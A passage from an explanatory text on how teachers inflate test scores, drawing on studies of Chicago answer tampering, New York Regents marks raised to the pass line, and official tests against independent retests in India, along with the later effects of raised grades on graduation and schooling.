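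In spring 2002 the city let the researchers test their predictions. According to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003), 117 classrooms took a closely monitored retest. The table shows average gains since the previous spring, in the test's standard score points.

| Classrooms | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
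| Suspicious answers, no large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chosen at random (subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Some of the drop in the first row could be regressional Goodhart, since a class picked for its large gain probably also had good luck. The third row controls for this, because Jacob and Levitt picked those classes for large gains too. The comparison is cleaner in maths, where the two groups started with nearly equal gains. On the retest, the suspected classes lost 10.7 points and the others lost 3.3.

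Cheating also responded to incentives. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools with low reading scores on probation, and soon afterwards it started holding back pupils who missed minimum scores. Cheating then rose in low-achieving classrooms but not in others. It was less common where it took more work, as in mixed-grade classes where the two grades took different tests.

Jacob and Levitt report average gains but not correlations between scores and knowledge. Tampering on this scale may only slightly lower the citywide correlation. If teachers raised scores by one standard deviation in a random 5% of classrooms, a correlation of 0.80 would fall to 0.78. It would fall somewhat further if, as in Chicago, they did so mostly in weak classes. Tampering is a bigger problem for anyone trying to identify the best teachers, because cheating is concentrated in the classrooms with the largest gains.

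### Marks raised to the pass line in New York

High school pupils in New York State take the Regents exams, which are marked out of 100. During the years in question, a pupil needed at least 55 or 65 in five core subjects to graduate, depending on the year and the type of diploma. Until 2012, teachers at the pupil's own school marked the exams, and they had to re-mark maths and science papers that scored between 60 and 64.

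Dee, Dobbie and colleagues examined 1.6 million core exams from New York City between 2004 and 2010 in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of scores, leaving out the range around each pass mark, and compared the curve with the actual counts. Fewer exams than the curve predicted scored just below the pass marks of 55 and 65, and a roughly equal number of extra exams scored at or just above them. They estimate that teachers had raised the scores on about 6% of all exams, and on 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short.

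The jumps could be large, with pupils 14 times as likely to get 65 as 64 in history, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education. Teachers could usually award the missing points on an essay or another open question. The jumps at the same marks were smaller on a chemistry exam made up entirely of multiple-choice questions, and there were none on the city's tests for younger pupils, which the state marked centrally.

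Newspapers reported the pattern in February 2011, and the state changed the rules in two steps. Some schools joined a trial of central marking in 2012, a year before the rest, so Dee and colleagues could compare the two groups. The table shows the share of papers scoring just below 65 that teachers raised each June.

| Year | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 73% | 62% | Own school marks, second marking near the pass line |
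| 2011 | 17% | 13% | Own school marks, second marking banned |
| 2012 | 0.4% | 12% | Central marking in the trial schools only |
| 2013 | none detected | none detected | Central marking everywhere |

The teachers were more selective than the landlord, who raised every reading below 20 to exactly 20. They left low scores alone and raised fewer than half of the eligible ones. A pupil's chance of getting a raised score also depended on the school. A school at the 10th percentile raised 24% of marginal papers, while one at the 90th percentile raised 56%.

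Moving one paper in 17 by a few points out of 100 can barely change the overall correlation between scores and knowledge. The loss of information is concentrated at the pass mark of 65, and a score of 80 is as informative as before. Suppose that scores from 60 to 65 would be equally common under honest marking, and that teachers raise 44% of the papers between 60 and 64 to exactly 65. For every paper that earned a 65, another 2.2 would be raised to that score, so 69% of the pupils with a 65 would have failed under honest marking.

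Unlike the teachers in Chicago, these teachers do not seem to have done this to help their own careers or their schools' ratings. They raised 60% of marginal papers before the federal and city governments began to grade schools on these results, and 42% afterwards. In an experiment that paid schools bonuses for meeting targets based partly on Regents results, schools eligible for bonuses raised slightly fewer marginal papers than those that were not. Dee and colleagues think most teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing.

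### Official scores and retests in India

The best evidence on decoupling comes from Madhya Pradesh, a relatively poor Indian state that tests more than six million pupils a year. Teachers supervise the tests at their own school and mark the papers. The results don't affect anyone's pay or whether pupils move up a grade, but one teacher said that reporting low marks would bring "someone here from the administration with a stick".

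Singh and Berg (2024), in *Myths of Official Measurement*, compared official test answers from January 2017 with answers from an independent retest in 283 schools a month later. The retest repeated some of the official multiple-choice questions, so they could compare each pupil's two answers to the same question. They also compared pupils' and schools' overall ranks on the two tests.

| | Maths | Hindi |
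|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, official test | 64% | 72% |
| Correct answers, retest | 25% | 38% |
| Slope between pupils' ranks on the two tests | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Slope between schools' ranks on the two tests | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| How much likelier a right answer on the retest was after a right answer on the official test, ordinary grades | 4 points | 13 points |
| The same, grade 8 | 13 points | 21 points |

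The last row differs because the state took precautions in grade 8, giving pupils different versions of the paper and having another school mark their answers. In maths, the precautions tripled the information that a right answer on the official test gave about the retest. They also cut average score inflation from 54 to 31 points in maths and from 36 to 9 in Hindi. Singh and Berg compared grades within the same schools, but the pupils and questions differed between grades, and the improvement in agreement between the official test and the retest in Hindi is only borderline significant.

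Their other explanations for the gap were that pupils tried less hard on the retest or had forgotten what they revised for the official test. Neither explains why the gap should shrink so much in grade 8. Observers sat in on official tests in 51 classrooms. They saw pupils copying in 50, and teachers left the room for part of the test in 20.

Singh and Berg stress how much of the ranking survived. But when both variables are percentile ranks, the slope is roughly a rank correlation, and 0.38 is not very high. If the scores were normally distributed with that correlation, a pupil in the top half on the official maths test would also be in the top half on the retest only about 62% of the time.

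Part of that disagreement would exist without any cheating, because the retest has errors too. If the retest's correlation with knowledge is 0.80, the product rule for two instruments gives a correlation with knowledge of about 0.48 for the official maths score and 0.63 for the Hindi score. Nobody knows the retest's actual correlation, and the calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. Pupils averaged 25% on the maths retest, which is what they would get by guessing if each question had four options, so the repeated questions may be a poor measure of what individual pupils knew.

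Scores were inflated more for weaker pupils. In Hindi, the inflation was just over 40 points for pupils who had been in the bottom tenth the year before, and under 15 for those in the top tenth. This made weak pupils look more like strong ones, just as China's dirty cities looked more like its clean ones. Schools also kept much the same rank from year to year in the official figures, but that is weaker evidence that the ranks are right, since a school's cheating habits may be just as stable.

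Singh and Berg suspect that the ranks stayed informative because officials paid attention to grades and not to ranks. The share of schools with the failing grades D and E fell from 21% to 3% in four years. If officials rewarded rank instead, teachers would have a reason to compete in cheating, and the remaining information might disappear.

#### Replacing the paper with a tablet

An earlier paper with the same main title, *Myths of Official Measurement* (Singh, 2020), also describes an experiment in Andhra Pradesh, another Indian state. The experiment randomly assigned groups of neighbouring schools to give a grade 4 test on paper (768 schools) or on tablets (1,694 schools). The paper test already had the precautions used for grade 8 in Madhya Pradesh, with several versions of the test and marking outside the school.

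A tablet showed one question at a time, which made copying harder, and nobody could correct an answer afterwards. An official also had to bring the tablets and collect them, so an outsider was in the school during the test. The experiment can't separate these effects.

Researchers retested pupils in 117 of the schools within two weeks, on paper and under supervision. Official scores from paper tests were 16 to 20 percentage points above the retest scores. Official scores from tablet tests were 2 to 4 points below the retest scores, perhaps because the pupils weren't used to tablets, but this difference was not statistically significant.

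Singh also checked for suspicious answers with a statistical method from an earlier study in Italy. The check flagged 38% to 43% of the classrooms tested on paper and 2% to 5% of those tested on tablets. The retest showed that the check works reasonably well, since inflation averaged 17 to 21 points in the flagged schools and close to zero in the others.

These figures are also averages, so they don't give the correlation between pupils' scores and their knowledge. But two other findings suggest that the paper scores were also less useful for comparing pupils and schools. Many pupils scored near the maximum, where scores can't distinguish good pupils from very good ones. The gap between paper and tablet scores was 3 to 8 points larger in private schools than in government ones, so a parent who compared the two kinds of school on paper results would have overrated the private ones.

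### Why these retests can't isolate coaching

A supervised retest removes the effect of altered answers but not the effect of coaching. Chicago's retest was another version of the same exam, so coaching for the first could also raise scores on the second. The classes with large gains and normal answers kept nearly all of those gains, which shows that their teachers hadn't altered the answers. The retest doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing more maths and how much came from practice with that kind of exam.

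Separating gains in knowledge from gains due to coaching requires a different test of the same subject, with low stakes and an unfamiliar format. Gains in knowledge should appear on both tests, and gains from coaching mostly on the original. None of the retests in Chicago or India was designed for that comparison, so they can't measure how much coaching decouples scores from knowledge.

Schools prepare pupils for the test as well as the subject. Dee and colleagues cite research in which some teachers facing pressure over results narrowed their lessons to the tested material, while others concentrated on pupils near a threshold. Narrowing lessons is harder to classify than practice in filling in answer sheets, because a pupil who spends the year on fractions, which fill the test, does learn fractions. The score overstates their knowledge of maths as a whole but not of the part on the test.

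Some ways of raising test scores have nothing to do with lessons. Jacob and Levitt mention studies in which schools served higher-calorie meals on test days, which might help pupils concentrate without teaching them anything. They also mention evidence that schools were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during testing. This raises the average by changing which pupils take the test, and each remaining score is as informative as before.

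### When a score changes what the pupil learns next

Changing a score has no effect on what the pupil knows that day. It can affect what they know two years later, because schools use scores to decide who repeats a course and who graduates:

knowledge now → score → later schooling → later knowledge

The thermostat created the same kind of path, from the reading to the later temperature.

Dee and colleagues used the change in New York's marking rules to measure how raised marks affected graduation. They compared pupils who had scored around 65 in maths, science or global history with pupils who had scored higher, before and after the change. Once teachers stopped raising marks, the share of pupils scoring around 65 who passed at the first attempt fell by 27 percentage points, and the share who graduated from high school fell by 4.6 points. If the new rules affected graduation only through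 passing, raising a mark to a pass increased a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points (4.6/27).

Out of 100 marginal pupils who failed because nobody raised their mark, they estimate that:

- about 50 retook the exam, passed and graduated with an ordinary diploma
- about 23 never passed, but would not have graduated anyway
- about 17 missed out on a diploma that a raised mark would have given them
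- about 10 retook the exam, passed and went on to the coursework for an advanced diploma, which they would not have done with a raised mark

So a raised mark kept some pupils in school and let others move on before they had learned the basics. The evidence for the second effect is weaker, as the estimate of 10 has a standard error of 5. Pupils with raised marks were also 14 percentage points less likely to score 75 or more within two years, but part of that difference is automatic. Pupils who have already passed rarely retake the exam, so their scores usually don't reflect what they have learned since.

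In Sweden the long-run effects look more clearly positive. Diamond and Persson (2016), in *The Long-term Consequences of Teacher Discretion in Grading of High-stakes Tests*, found that teachers raised the marks of pupils who had "a bad test day" on a national maths test, without favouring either sex or discriminating against immigrants. According to Dee and colleagues' summary, pupils with raised marks got between half a year and a year more education than pupils whose scores were just outside the range that teachers adjusted. A summary of Diamond and Persson's research also lists better grades in later classes, fewer teenage births and higher earnings.

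Diamond and Persson suggest that a higher grade changes how pupils see their own ability, and so how hard they work, and also how teachers see them. If so, the grade affects what pupils later know, even though it doesn't itself teach them maths and even where no rule depends on it.

The Swedish teachers may also have made some scores more accurate. A teacher who has taught a pupil all year knows things that a single exam can miss. In the thermometer example, suppose someone who knows the true temperature corrects every reading that is too low and leaves the others alone. The average reading rises by 1.2 degrees, but the correlation with temperature also rises, from 0.80 to 0.92. How close teachers come to this depends on how well they can tell whether a low score is due to a bad day or to weak ability.

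These later effects make it harder to detect tampering from what happens to pupils afterwards. A researcher might check an exam by comparing the graduation rates of pupils who passed and pupils who failed. In New York, those who passed would have graduated more often even if every mark near the passing line had been invented, because pupils had to pass to graduate.
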